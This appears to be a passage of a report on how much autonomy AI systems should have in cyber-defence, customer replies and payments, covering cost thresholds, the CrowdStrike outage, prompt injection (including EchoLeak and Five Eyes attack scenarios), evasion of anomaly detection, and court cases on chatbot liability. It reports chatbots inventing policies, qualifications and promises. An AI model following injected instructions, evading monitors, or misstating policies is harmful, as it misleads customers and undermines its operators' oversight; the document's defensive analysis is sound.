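Blocking now should be compared with blocking after a review, so only the harm done during the wait counts. Suppose a review takes an hour, and a real attack has a 50% chance of spreading in that time and causing a £500,000 breach. If the alert is true, waiting costs £250,000 on average. If it is false, disconnecting the clerk's laptop for an hour costs perhaps £40. By the cost rule, blocking at once is worthwhile if the alert has more than a 0.016% chance of being true.

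For the server that takes customers' orders, a wrong shutdown might cost £50,000. The probability that the attack is real then has to exceed 50,000 / 300,000, or about 17%. If an analyst can review the alert within five minutes, and a real attack has a 5% chance of spreading in that time, waiting costs £25,000 when the attack is real. A wrong shutdown still costs £50,000 if the server takes an hour to restart, so the threshold rises to 67%. Acting without approval is more useful at 3 a.m. than at noon because an analyst takes longer to respond.

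However, the company can't apply the 0.016% threshold for laptops to every alert. About 990 of its 1,000 daily alerts are false. A company with 650 laptops that quarantined one for each false alert would quarantine every laptop about one and a half times a day on average. The £40 estimate would then be far too low, because hardly anyone could work.

Autonomous blocking is therefore practical only for alerts that are rarely false. Hutchins gives the example of credential dumping, in which an intruder copies stored login details from a computer's memory. Ordinary work rarely triggers these alerts, and he recommends that most of them lead to an immediate quarantine and a lock on the affected accounts. Security products can already do this without generative AI. A new anomaly, such as activity at an unusual hour, is much weaker grounds for a block.

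Little has been published on how much harm mistaken containment does. Darktrace reports that its software responded autonomously to 58% of incidents at one American municipality and saved 4,316 hours of staff time, but doesn't say how many responses were wrong or how much work they interrupted.

Other defensive measures provide indirect evidence at best. In *Sophos CEO On Why The Push To Prevent AI Attacks* (Alspach, 2026), the head of the security company Sophos suggests that hurried patching and hardening contributed to the disruptive outages of November 2026. Dataminr's *Understanding Recent Outages and Evaluating Proper Responses* (2026) instead points to system strain and maintenance. Neither account measures the cost of a wrong block. The second premise is convincing for a single laptop, but a company would need to collect its own figures before relying on it for a server.

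### Can staff undo a wrong block?

Hutchins defends automatic quarantine on the grounds that a company can reconnect a computer and unlock an account, but "can't un-ransom a network". This is a good reason to block temporarily rather than delete files. But restoring a connection doesn't always undo the harm done while it was down.

*The Microsoft Outage Left 15 Hotel Guests Poisoned by Chlorine* (Paganini, 2026) describes an extreme case in which a hotel in Germany relied on email for its chlorine alarm, and the alert didn't get through during a Microsoft 365 outage in November 2026. Defensive software that mistakenly blocked a mail server could have the same effect, though none was involved here. At the spare-parts company, staff might restore email after two hours and find that a factory's urgent order had arrived too late to keep its production line running.

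A block can also affect more than its target. Petrov (2026), in *Beyond the AI Kill Switch*, describes a Darktrace laboratory test with an AI agent that manages cloud servers. When the agent used a tool at an unusual time to request a list of servers, the software disabled the role that gave the agent access to the tool. This stopped the next request without shutting down the agent. Petrov presents this as precise containment, but warns that other tools sharing the role could also lose access. The test shows that the software can make a narrow block. Because the request was ordinary except for its timing, the test does not show whether the software can identify when a block is justified.

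### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

Much of the harm from a faulty update to defensive software can remain after the company withdraws the update. The most damaging failure of such software began on 19 July 2024, when CrowdStrike sent an automatic update with new data for detecting attacks to Falcon, its endpoint security product. Part of Falcon runs in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole computer.

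CrowdStrike later explained that the new detection data referred to 21 input fields while the software supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the missing field, it read memory it shouldn't have, and Windows crashed. Many computers crashed again each time they restarted. CrowdStrike had not caught the mismatch in its checks before release.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed treatment. Many computers couldn't stay on long enough to download the correction, so technicians had to start them in a special mode and delete the faulty file by hand. CrowdStrike reported that about 97% of its Windows sensors were back online six days later. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion among the largest American companies, excluding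 Microsoft.

The outage shows how far an error can spread when security software has deep access to millions of machines, although it did not result from an AI decision and does not measure how often AI blocks something wrongly. CrowdStrike responded by releasing such updates in stages and giving customers more control over when they received them. Companies can similarly limit how many machines autonomous response software may isolate before a person has to approve more.

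### Conditions that advocates accept

Some advocates of autonomy also want firm limits. Rik Ferguson, whom EM360Tech identifies as a vice president at the security vendor Forescout, calls his approach "Assume Autonomy". Computer Weekly's *Assume autonomy* sets out four conditions for this approach. The software must have information on what a device does and what depends on it, start with tightly limited actions, be able to reverse them quickly, and show why it acted. The article adds that a company can't safely automate decisions about equipment it can't see. Forescout sells tools for finding such equipment, but Canale's results without a device inventory suggest that the point is sound.

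The article also criticizes human approval, arguing that a disengaged analyst who approves actions without context provides no meaningful oversight. But the analysts in Bono's study were better at questioning the software when it raised an alarm than when it indicated there was no threat. Asking analysts to confirm the software's decisions may therefore work better when it proposes a block than when it closes an alert.

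In an interview with KBKast (2026), Sean Duca, who runs the security start-up getsoteria.ai, argues that an autonomous security operations centre (SOC) needs both confidence and permission before it acts. A system could be 99% sure that an order server is infected and still lack permission to shut it down. Duca also argues that the software mustn't be able to change its own limits.

Duca also describes testing software in "shadow mode", where it records what it would have done while people make the decisions. His threshold is 85% agreement with threat hunters. As with Elastic's agents, a high agreement rate alone isn't enough, because the disagreements might include every case in which the software would have shut down an important server. A company should read the disagreements and estimate how much harm the software's choice would have caused in each.

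### The NCSC's objection

In *One does not simply defend agentically* (September 2026), Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued that defenders can't use AI in the way attackers can. He began with the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political. An attacker may need to know whether an exploit exists for a particular weakness, but a defender also has to decide what interruptions the organisation can tolerate.

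Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports the rest of Chismon's argument. Attacks are suitable for automation because the attacker's software gets a clear signal when an exploit works, whereas a defender often has no clear sign of success. Defenders also work on live systems, where a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the disruption they were trying to prevent. Chismon writes that some board members would see little difference between an attack and a botched defence. He concludes that a person must weigh each action and answer for it.

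In Sysdig's case, the attacker's AI agent encrypted the victim's data without saving the key, which made recovery impossible. This was a serious mistake, but it mostly harmed the victim. A defensive agent that made the same mistake would destroy its own organisation's data.

It can also be hard to tell whether an action has worked. The Hacker News' *AI Decision Models and Their Impact on AI SOC Platforms* (2026) reports that, of the infected computers found in live scans, security software had already marked 51% as dealt with. This shows that a report of successful containment can be wrong, but it doesn't show how often repairs fail, because the figure leaves out computers that were successfully cleaned. An intruder may have left a second program behind, or taken a password that still works on another machine.

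Chismon's objection is strongest against software that changes many live systems or repairs them without supervision, and weaker against disconnecting one laptop for an hour, where staff can at least check that the upload stopped. He recommends starting with low-risk jobs, such as summarising threat information for analysts, and judging other uses by their reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) likewise associates AI agents with repetitive, well-defined and low-risk tasks.

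Others are sceptical for similar reasons. *Why We Can't Let AI Take the Wheel of Cyber Defense* (Durbin, 2026) objects to the sales promise that a company can install an autonomous system and leave it to deal with security problems. Chismon and Hutchins both advise companies to keep improving ordinary security instead of waiting for AI to protect them. For example, restricting what each account can access limits what an intruder can do, without anyone having to decide in the middle of the night whether to block something.

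### Cyber Shield

The NCSC is nevertheless building autonomous defences. In their joint Cyber Shield programme, the agency and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology plan to use "red" agents to find weaknesses and "blue" agents to defend against attacks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered "Cyber Shield" for Defense*, the agency says it is doing this because activities that once took attackers weeks can now take minutes, and because it expects fully autonomous attacks soon.

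The plan includes scanning important British internet addresses for weaknesses, sharing findings among organisations and blocking known malicious domains across the country. Some agents would work nationally and others under the control of individual organisations. The NCSC intends to test them first with government departments and operators of critical services, before moving to commercial versions.

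This is consistent with Chismon, who says safe autonomous defence remains an unsolved research problem and that Cyber Shield will publish a research agenda on it. The plan's reach makes his warning more important. If the spare-parts company wrongly blocks a supplier's domain, its own buyers notice, but the same mistake by a national system may cut off every customer of that supplier at once.

In Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* (2026), security companies welcomed the plan but doubted that organisations could use it quickly. An Illumio director cited old equipment, slow patching and the cost for public bodies. Kevin Marriott of Immersive asked who would act on the weaknesses that the agents find. Michael Jepson of CybaVerse said that many breaches begin with weak passwords or poor configuration, which an AI agent might not flag. These companies have their own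 products and services to sell, but the NCSC also acknowledges "significant delivery challenges".

### Replies, refunds and payments

Speed is a much weaker reason to skip approval in correspondence than in cyber-defence. A customer who received the wrong pump seals wants a quick answer, but waiting 20 minutes for an employee to check the reply will rarely do much harm. If a message about a relief valve is urgent, the software should alert someone immediately instead of writing its own safety advice.

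It also matters whether the software is stopping something or sending something out. A security system usually stops something, which staff can often allow later, while correspondence software usually sends out something, such as a promise or money, that the company may not be able to take back. The closest equivalent to blocking the clerk's upload is holding a payment, such as one to the valve supplier's new bank account, and the software can safely do that by itself.

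In April 2025, an AI system answering customer support messages for Cursor, an AI tool for writing software, told a user about a policy that did not exist. Some users had found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. When one of them wrote to support, the AI system sent a reply signed "Sam", which said that a security policy limited each subscription to one device.

The user posted the reply on Reddit, and others said they were cancelling their subscriptions. Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, apologised publicly and explained that customers could use several machines. He said a change meant to make logins more secure might have caused the problem. The company refunded the user and said it would label AI replies to support emails.

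Cursor could correct the policy within hours, but it couldn't take back the email or be sure of winning back customers who had left. The software could also have given the same answer to anyone with the same problem. A company may even have to honour a false promise. Human approval would have taken little time here, but it would have helped only if the employee checked the policy instead of accepting a plausible explanation for the fault.

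The company can still let the software send many replies without approval, such as acknowledgements and answers that quote an approved policy. It could require approval for any reply the software can't match to existing text. The software could still quote the wrong policy, so staff should read a sample of the automatic replies.

### Reversibility, reach and time limits

The spare-parts company might begin with the following limits and change them as it learns how often the software is wrong.

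| Action | Harm from waiting an hour | Undoing a mistake | Who a mistake affects | Initial arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block one type of connection from a laptop | Possible theft of files | Quick | One employee | Act and report |
| Quarantine a laptop after credential dumping | Possible spread of the attack | Quick, though work is lost | One employee | Act and report |
| Shut down the order server | Possible spread of the attack | Slow, with lost orders | All customers | Confirm, with someone on call |
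| State a company policy in new words | Usually slight | A correction may come too late | Anyone who asks the same question | Confirm |
| Refund £30 | Usually slight | Difficult | One customer at a time | Act and report, up to a daily total |
| Pay a supplier's new account | Usually slight | Often impossible | The company and the supplier | Confirm after a phone call |

The best starting point for deciding what an AI system may do without prior approval is whether the action can be reversed, provided that the company also considers the consequences. A refund is hard to reverse, but the company may accept the risk because the amount is small. If it allows 50 automatic refunds of £30 a day, it can lose at most £1,500 a day before someone has to intervene. If the system shuts down an order server, staff can restore it more easily than they could recover a stolen payment, but even a short shutdown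 can be expensive.

Limiting how many devices the software can affect without approval protects the company if an action proves harder to reverse than expected. The limit should cover all the actions that one mistake could cause, because a faulty rule may quarantine hundreds of laptops one at a time. If the software may isolate only five laptops an hour, a faulty rule can disconnect 40 during an eight-hour night instead of all 650. However, a fast worm could infect the rest while the software waits, so when the software reaches its limit, it should phone someone who can authorise more.

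Time limits reduce the harm from mistakes that nobody notices. A block might expire after an hour unless an analyst renews it. But if it starts at 3.10 a.m. and the first analyst arrives at eight, an intruder has almost four hours to continue after it expires. The company could block a laptop until half an hour after the shift begins, but it would have to pay for someone to be on call for a server that customers need overnight.

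A time limit can also work the other way, with an action going ahead unless someone objects in time. This suits a security block that becomes more urgent with every minute. It is a poor way to approve payments, because a payment would go through whenever the responsible employee was too ill or busy to respond.

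## Messages and logs written to mislead the system

A limit of 50 automatic refunds a day works well when the software's mistakes are accidental, because they will rarely reach the limit. But if a criminal discovers what kind of complaint produces a £30 refund, the company could lose the full £1,500 every day, or nearly £550,000 a year.

Accuracy on ordinary cases is a poor guide to this risk. In a test on past mail, few of the senders were trying to make the software fail, and an attacker can keep trying. Suppose a filter catches 99% of fraudulent emails in a test. If its mistakes are independent, a criminal who sends 200 different versions of an email has a 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ chance, or about 87%, of getting at least one through. The criminal can then reuse the version that worked.

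Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* that their system graded the risk of alerts correctly 94.2% of the time and tolerated corrupted data. Tolerating damaged logs is different from resisting log entries that an intruder has written to look harmless, and the paper lists prompt injection and evasion as separate risks.

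Planted attacks have a similar weakness, because they cover only techniques the testers know, while real attackers look for whatever the agent misses. A company therefore also needs testers who change their approach when the agent catches them. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends such tests in the guidance on AI agents that it wrote with its counterparts in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand). The agencies acknowledge that small changes in wording can alter the results of current tests.

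### Prompt injection

In prompt injection, someone places text in a message or log for a language model to take as an instruction. To process the complaint about pump seals, the company's software joins its own instructions to the customer's email and gives the model both as one text. The model then predicts what text should come next. If the email contains an instruction to approve a refund, the model may follow it as though the company had written it.

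Logs carry the same risk because outsiders can influence the contents of some of them. A record of a failed login may include whatever name the person typed. An agent investigating an alert about that login reads this text along with the security team's instructions, and the text could lead it to close the alert. In the records, this would look like any other wrongly closed alert.

The furniture seller's "drop table" alarms came from a rule against an older attack, SQL injection. Developers can prevent that attack by sending the database its command and the customer's text separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. Language models have no equivalent safeguard. The usual remedies for prompt injection include detecting injections, labelling the data and training models to prioritise instructions. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025) argues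 that they all try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks one.

A filter that stops nine injections in ten still reduces the number of successful attacks, so Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* probably goes too far when it concludes that such measures are doomed to fail. The Five Eyes guidance, which the NCSC helped to write, recommends filters but says that input controls only "partially mitigate" the risks. According to The Record, the NCSC's author calls prompt injection a "residual risk" that no product can fully remove, and managing it may mean using language models for fewer things.

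The NCSC prefers to compare a language model to a "confused deputy", a program with extensive access that an outsider tricks into using that access on their behalf. For example, a customer can't open a company's refund system, but an agent that reads the customer's email may have access to it. The advice is to assume that outsiders will sometimes control the agent, and to work out how much damage it could then do.

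### EchoLeak

In June 2025, Microsoft announced that it had fixed a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's emails and files. An attacker could have stolen data by sending an email, without the recipient clicking on anything. Aim Security, the company that found the flaw, named it EchoLeak.

The flaw could have exposed everything Copilot had access to, such as chat histories, Teams conversations and documents in OneDrive and SharePoint, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Aim said the default settings had left most organisations at risk, but there was no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against a customer.

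Aim reported the problem in January, and the repair took nearly five months. TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent* reports that Microsoft first tried to block the attack's routes through the affected apps, but this failed because the AI behaved unpredictably and the attack had so many possible routes. Microsoft had a fix ready by April, then found further flaws in May. The final update reached customers automatically. Until then, their data was at risk if an attacker found the same problem.

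Aim's researchers told Fortune (2025) that EchoLeak came from a basic design flaw in AI agents, not just in Copilot. They had studied Copilot partly to develop protections, so they had an interest in presenting the problem as general. But Willison (2025), a software developer, had already seen similar leaks in a dozen other products. He attributes them to a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to text from untrusted sources and a way to send data out. Software that looks up customer records, reads emails from strangers and sends replies without approval has all three.

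### Supplier impersonation and bank-detail fraud

Some fraudulent messages don't need to mislead the classifier. For example, a criminal who has taken over the valve supplier's mailbox could use it to send the request to pay future invoices into a new account.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Category | Correct, "supplier account changes" |
| Sender's address | Matches the supplier record |
| Check digits in the account number | Valid, because the account exists |
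| Next invoice against the order and delivery note | Match, because the supplier did deliver the valves |
| Email asking the sender to confirm | The criminal confirms |
| Call to the number already on file | The supplier knows nothing about the change |

A more accurate classifier would classify the email the same way, because it does ask for a change of bank details. A criminal's request can score higher than a genuine supplier's if it is written more clearly. Poor spelling has also become a less useful warning sign, because criminals now use AI to research their targets and write tailored messages, as the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) warned in May.

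Only a phone call to the supplier exposes the fraud, because the criminal controls the supplier's mailbox but not its phone. If a call costs £5 and a fraudulent change of bank details would divert £60,000 before anyone noticed, the cost rule justifies a call whenever the probability of fraud is above 5 / 60,005, or about one in 12,000. The company should therefore call about every request, whatever score the software gives it. The call is useless if staff dial a number given in the email, or if the criminal has already had the number on file changed, so staff should also confirm any request to change a supplier's phone number by calling the old number.

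Attackers can also exploit an AI agent that has access to both email and payments. The Five Eyes guidance describes an imagined company whose procurement agent can use the company's financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent relies on, then uses the agent's access to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because they record the actions of a trusted agent, so the attack takes longer to discover.

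### Intruders who stay within normal behaviour

An intruder who has a clerk's password can avoid anomaly detection by imitating the clerk's usual activity, or by changing that activity so gradually that the software comes to classify the new pattern as normal.

An intruder who copies files slowly to avoid detection has to stay on the network longer, which gives employees and other security tools more chances to detect the intrusion. Anomaly detection can therefore be useful even against an intruder it never flags, because it slows the theft. It is less of an obstacle to spies, who can often wait for months.

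An attacker using an AI agent's stolen credentials may be even harder to detect than one using the clerk's password. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that detectors tuned to normal behaviour can miss an impostor until a confirmed anomaly appears. An agent's normal behaviour may also be very broad. Searching thousands of records at 3 a.m. would be strange for the clerk but routine for an agent that investigates alerts.

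One remedy is to plant a decoy, such as a file of invented supplier accounts that no employee or agent has any reason to open. Opening it is suspicious regardless of when it happens or how much is read, so an intruder gains little by imitating a clerk's habits. The decoy won't catch an intruder who never finds it.

### Provoking a block

Once defensive software can act without approval, an outsider may try to make it block legitimate activity. Repeated failed attempts to log in as a clerk may get the clerk's account locked. A more elaborate imitation of an attack might lead the software to cut off a supplier or shut down the order server, without the outsider getting into the network. If each shutdown cost £50,000, ten would cost the company as much as a £500,000 breach. After several false blocks, staff might also switch the protection off, leaving the network open to a real attack.

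The company can make the software harder to mislead by letting it act automatically only on evidence that outsiders can't easily imitate. Anyone on the internet can produce failed logins, but signs of credential dumping come from inside a computer. A person should still confirm any shutdown of the order server. This delays the response to a real attack, but it prevents outsiders from using the software to shut the server down.

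### The AI tool in the Binance theft

In October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, partly by using one of the company's own AI tools. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's account. In June, an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallets downloaded a compromised developer tool. The company noticed the malware and gave him a new computer and new login details, but by then the attackers knew his job and whom he worked with. In September they approached a second engineer with a fake job offer and sent him a coding test that contained malware. His computer's security software didn't detect it, according to Muncaster's *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (2026).

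On 20 October, the attackers used the second engineer's computer to reach an internal AI tool, then used it to take over the machines of two colleagues who worked on the wallets. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorises transfers. Greig (2026) reports in *Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft* that the first transfers were worth almost $400 million. These alerted Binance, but another $1.4 billion in bitcoin left while it was investigating, and dozens more transactions followed. Binance said it lost time because it had to devise procedures for revoking access while the attack was under way. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied involvement.

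Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that only the attackers' use of the victim's AI was new. The other steps included a fake recruiter, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission, and "none of it required a model", he told The Jerusalem Post for *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. The published timeline supports him. Segal's company makes software that looks for suspicious activity in video calls, so he would gain more by stressing the fake interviews.

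Muncaster doesn't explain what the attackers did with the tool. They may have deceived its language model or used access that the engineer already had. Protection against prompt injection would help only in the first case, but tighter permissions could help in both. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls. It has also expanded its AI-based anomaly detection, which may be less useful against an intruder who works through an approved tool.

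Segal also suggests that companies promise in advance not to punish employees who report running malware during a job interview, because those employees have a reason to keep quiet about it.

### Limiting what a deceived system can do

Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access its task requires. Software that sorts mail doesn't need to make payments, and software that answers questions about orders needs to see only the sender's orders. This limits the damage from any deception, including kinds nobody has thought of yet. Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent that investigates alerts, because it may have to search logs from the whole company.

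A company can also separate reading from acting. For the refund request, this could work as follows.

1. A language model reads the email. It has no tools and can't send anything.
2. It fills in a record with a category from a fixed list, an order number and an amount.
3. Ordinary software checks the record and rejects, for example, a refund larger than the order.
4. A second program acts on the record without ever receiving the email.

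An injected instruction could still put a false amount in the record, but it couldn't make the second program email the customer database to a stranger. The separation is weaker if the record includes a free-text summary and the second program is also a language model, because the summary may pass the instruction on to that model.

This arrangement gives less protection for security alerts. An intruder who gets the first model to record an alert as harmless has succeeded, because the second program will then close it. The company could require evidence from a source the intruder can't write to, such as a protected calendar of approved scans, before the software closes an alert.

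### The Five Eyes guidance

The Five Eyes guidance, published in May 2026, supports both measures. It suggests separate roles for agents, such as "Reader" and "Actuator", and says agents should not be able to change their own privileges. Systems should also check permission for each request. In one of its imagined cases, a customer-support agent checks permissions only when it starts up, and an attacker who compromises its scheduling component then reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies want people, rather than the agent, to decide which actions need human approval, and they want logs kept where agents can't alter them.

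The guidance recommends approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and by a person as well when the stakes are high. Several agents may offer little protection against deliberate deception if they all use the same model and read the same misleading text. A person may also miss the deception, since nearly half of the analysts in Bono's trial missed a malicious email that the agent had cleared. Reviewers need evidence from outside the message, just as accounts staff need the supplier's phone number.

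The guidance is based on expert judgement and imagined cases, not on measurements of how much each control reduces successful attacks. Its most restrictive advice is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which seems to exclude paying invoices and closing security alerts. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) encouraged organisations to keep adopting AI for cyber-defence, but to start with lower-risk uses and have people approve high-impact actions. Under that advice, the spare-parts company could let an agent collect evidence about alerts now, but let it close them only after it had resisted testers' attempts to deceive it.

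## Who answers for a wrong decision

Even a well-tested system will make some mistakes. Accountability can mean having to explain a mistake, correct it or pay for it. These duties often fall on different people, and whoever caused the mistake may have none of them.

Suppose an automatic reply promises £500 to the customer who received the wrong pump seals, to compensate for the idle pump, although the company never pays for idle time. The software vendor may be the only one who can explain why the model added the promise. An employee can correct the mistake by sending the right seals and phoning the customer. The company may have to pay the £500, even though none of its staff wrote the reply. If a badly worded instruction from the vendor caused the error, the customer may still have no claim against the vendor, because the two have no contract.

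### The claim that the software is a separate agent

A company might try to avoid paying with the following argument.

1. A company is responsible for what its staff say on its behalf.
2. The software composed this reply by itself. No employee wrote it, approved it or could have predicted it.
3. The reply is therefore the software's own act, and the company isn't responsible for it.

The second step is often true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because companies also answer for the equipment they choose to use. The argument would also leave the customer with nobody to sue. As *Operational Agency* (2026) points out, the law treats an AI system as property, so it has no duties and can't be liable.

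### Moffatt v Air Canada

In November 2022, a Mr Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him he could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the airline issuing his ticket. He bought flights between Vancouver and Toronto at the standard price and then applied. The airline refused, because another page of its website ruled out reductions after purchase.

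Moffatt took his claim to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. Air Canada admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading but denied liability for them. The tribunal took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission" (quoted in Low, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). The tribunal considered the chatbot just part of the airline's website.

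Moffatt still had to prove negligent misrepresentation. According to the Canadian law firm Lerners, the tribunal found that the airline owed him a duty of care, that the chatbot's statement was misleading, that the airline had been negligent in making it, and that he relied on it and lost money as a result. The tribunal didn't expect him to know which of two contradictory pages was right. It awarded him 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, less than the 880.36 he had claimed, according to *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* (Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, 2026).

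The decision binds only Moffatt and Air Canada, and no other court has to follow it. Lawyers cite it because many countries have similar rules on careless statements. But liability under those rules usually depends on whether the company took reasonable care, so a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have a better defence than Air Canada did.

### The doctors' chatbot in Hamm

On 12 May 2026, a German court answered the separate-agent argument much more fully. The defendant, Aesthetify, offers cosmetic treatments, and its managing directors are doctors known in public as Dr Rick and Dr Nick. When someone asked the chatbot on its website whether they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, it said yes, although neither had that qualification. It also gave them two specialist titles that don't exist.

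The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued Aesthetify over its chatbot's answers. The company argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that nobody could establish what had caused the answers, and that a contractor had built it using only accurate text from Aesthetify. It added that consumers know chatbots make mistakes.

The Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected all of this. It compared the chatbot to a program that assembles contracts from a customer's answers, which Germany's Federal Court of Justice had treated as an act of the company behind it. No person decides on each contract either, but the company decides to offer the program. The judges also found that Aesthetify controlled what the chatbot said, because after the complaint it had added an instruction and a filter to stop the chatbot using the German word for a medical specialist. Aesthetify could have done this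 before launch, since prospective patients were bound to ask about qualifications. The company also had to answer for its contractor.

The court ordered Aesthetify to stop making the claims and to pay €260 towards the association's costs. It did not decide whether a company is responsible when a user provokes a false answer with a leading question. The ruling was not yet final in June because the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

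DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that these two cases may show a trend towards strict liability, meaning liability without fault. Moffatt is a poor example, because the tribunal found the airline had been careless. Hamm fits better, but an order to stop saying something is easier to get than compensation.

### Google's AI Overviews in Munich

On 28 May 2026, Munich Regional Court I (2026) ruled on Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results. In January, searches combining the name of a German publisher with the word for "scam" produced summaries that began with "Yes" and linked the publisher to subscription traps. The system had confused the publisher with other companies. The first source it cited was a law firm's article that didn't mention the publisher.

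German courts normally hold a search engine liable for other people's pages only after someone has notified it of an obvious violation. The Munich court gave three reasons for treating the summaries as Google's own statements instead.

- They presented the results in their own words and in their own order.
- They made claims that none of the linked pages contained.
- The publisher couldn't sue the owners of those pages, who had never made the claims, so it would have had no adequate remedy if Google weren't liable.

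Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that people remain liable for a false statement even if readers could check it. It also thought an overview would be much less useful if readers had to check every link.

The publisher and a related company won an injunction but no damages, and two of their complaints failed. Each violation of the injunction carries a fine of up to €250,000. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported that Google was set to appeal.

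A company's reply to its own customer is a simpler case than a search summary. Google summarises what other people have written about third parties, while the spare-parts company knows its own refund policy and can check a reply against it. Its customers also have good reason to rely on what it says about its own terms. So a different result for Google on appeal would do little to help a company whose chatbot misstates its prices.

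### Courts that decided differently

Four days after the Munich ruling, Regional Court Berlin II took a different view and rejected trademark and unfair-competition claims over AI search summaries, as Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) reports. It held that users understand the summaries as condensing other people's pages, with the operator merely providing the technology. The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the Berlin competition claims also failed for lack of a competitive relationship, according to kanzlei.biz's *LG Berlin II*.

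A Chinese court has considered whether a promise made by an AI application is binding. In June 2025 a user named Liang asked the application about a university, and it described a campus that didn't exist. When he challenged it, the application promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested that he sue. He sued for 9,999 yuan, as CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* recounts. The Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim in January 2026. According to Sixth Tone, the court reasoned that the AI had no legal status and so couldn't make a binding promise, and that the developer hadn't authorised it to make one. The court also required proof of fault, according to the law firm Gowling WLG.

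Both the Canadian tribunal and the Chinese court refused to treat the software as a legal person, yet the customer won in Canada and lost in China. That refusal therefore doesn't settle who pays. Moffatt had asked an airline about its own fares, whereas Liang had received an absurd offer from an application about the application's own accuracy. A business customer who receives a plausible offer of £500 from the company that sold the seals is closer to Moffatt's position.

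| Decision | What the system got wrong | Result | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia, 2024 | The airline's own refund policy | Damages | The parties |
| Hamm, May 2026 | The company's own doctors | Order to stop | The parties, if it survives an appeal |
| Munich, May 2026 | Another company's conduct | Temporary order to stop | The parties, subject to appeal |
| Berlin, June 2026 | Products and trademarks, according to the claimant | Claims rejected | The parties |
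| Hangzhou, January 2026 | A university campus and a promise to pay | Claim rejected | The parties, and final |

Legislation can go further than any of these cases. According to DLA Piper, California's AB 316 stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously. They may still argue that the harm was not foreseeable or that someone else was partly to blame.

### Schneier and Sanders's proposal

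Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. A company is liable for errors by the writers it hires and bound by contracts that its human agents sign. If it could avoid these obligations by using software, it would have a reason to replace careful people with error-prone software. They accept that liability may make some AI services unprofitable, because they think nobody has to accommodate systems that can't be trusted.

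*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) expects courts to hold the deployer bound by an AI system's actions, even if software doesn't meet the legal definition of an agent. It notes that a language model can't consent to act for anyone or owe the loyalty that a human agent owes. It expects courts to rely instead on the fact that the deployer configured the system, gave it access and presented it to the public as acting on the deployer's behalf.

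Agency law could also give companies a new excuse. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), principals (the people an agent acts for) often try to avoid liability by arguing that the agent exceeded its authority. The spare-parts company might say that it had authorised its software to answer questions, not to give away £500. The usual answer to this argument is the doctrine of ostensible authority, which binds a company if its own conduct led the customer to believe that the agent could make the promise. The tribunals in British Columbia and Hamm avoided the problem by treating the chatbot as part of the company's website or as its tool. For false statements, this approach protects customers better than calling the software an agent.

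A harder objection is that it can be unclear who the deployer is. Suppose a factory's AI purchasing assistant, supplied by a payments company, orders 400 valves instead of 40. The factory and the payments company could both be called its deployer. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) warns that such an agent might serve the platform that provides it rather than its user. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, adds that neither developers nor deployers can fully anticipate what these systems will do. Schneier and Sanders ask whether Visa will take responsibility for unwanted purchases by its planned assistants, but their rule doesn't settle that question.

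The agency idea can also make a vendor liable. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, a federal court in California allowed discrimination claims to proceed in *Mobley v. Workday* against Workday, whose software screens job applicants, on the theory that the company acted as the employers' agent. The court did not find in that ruling that Workday had discriminated.

### A misrouted invoice

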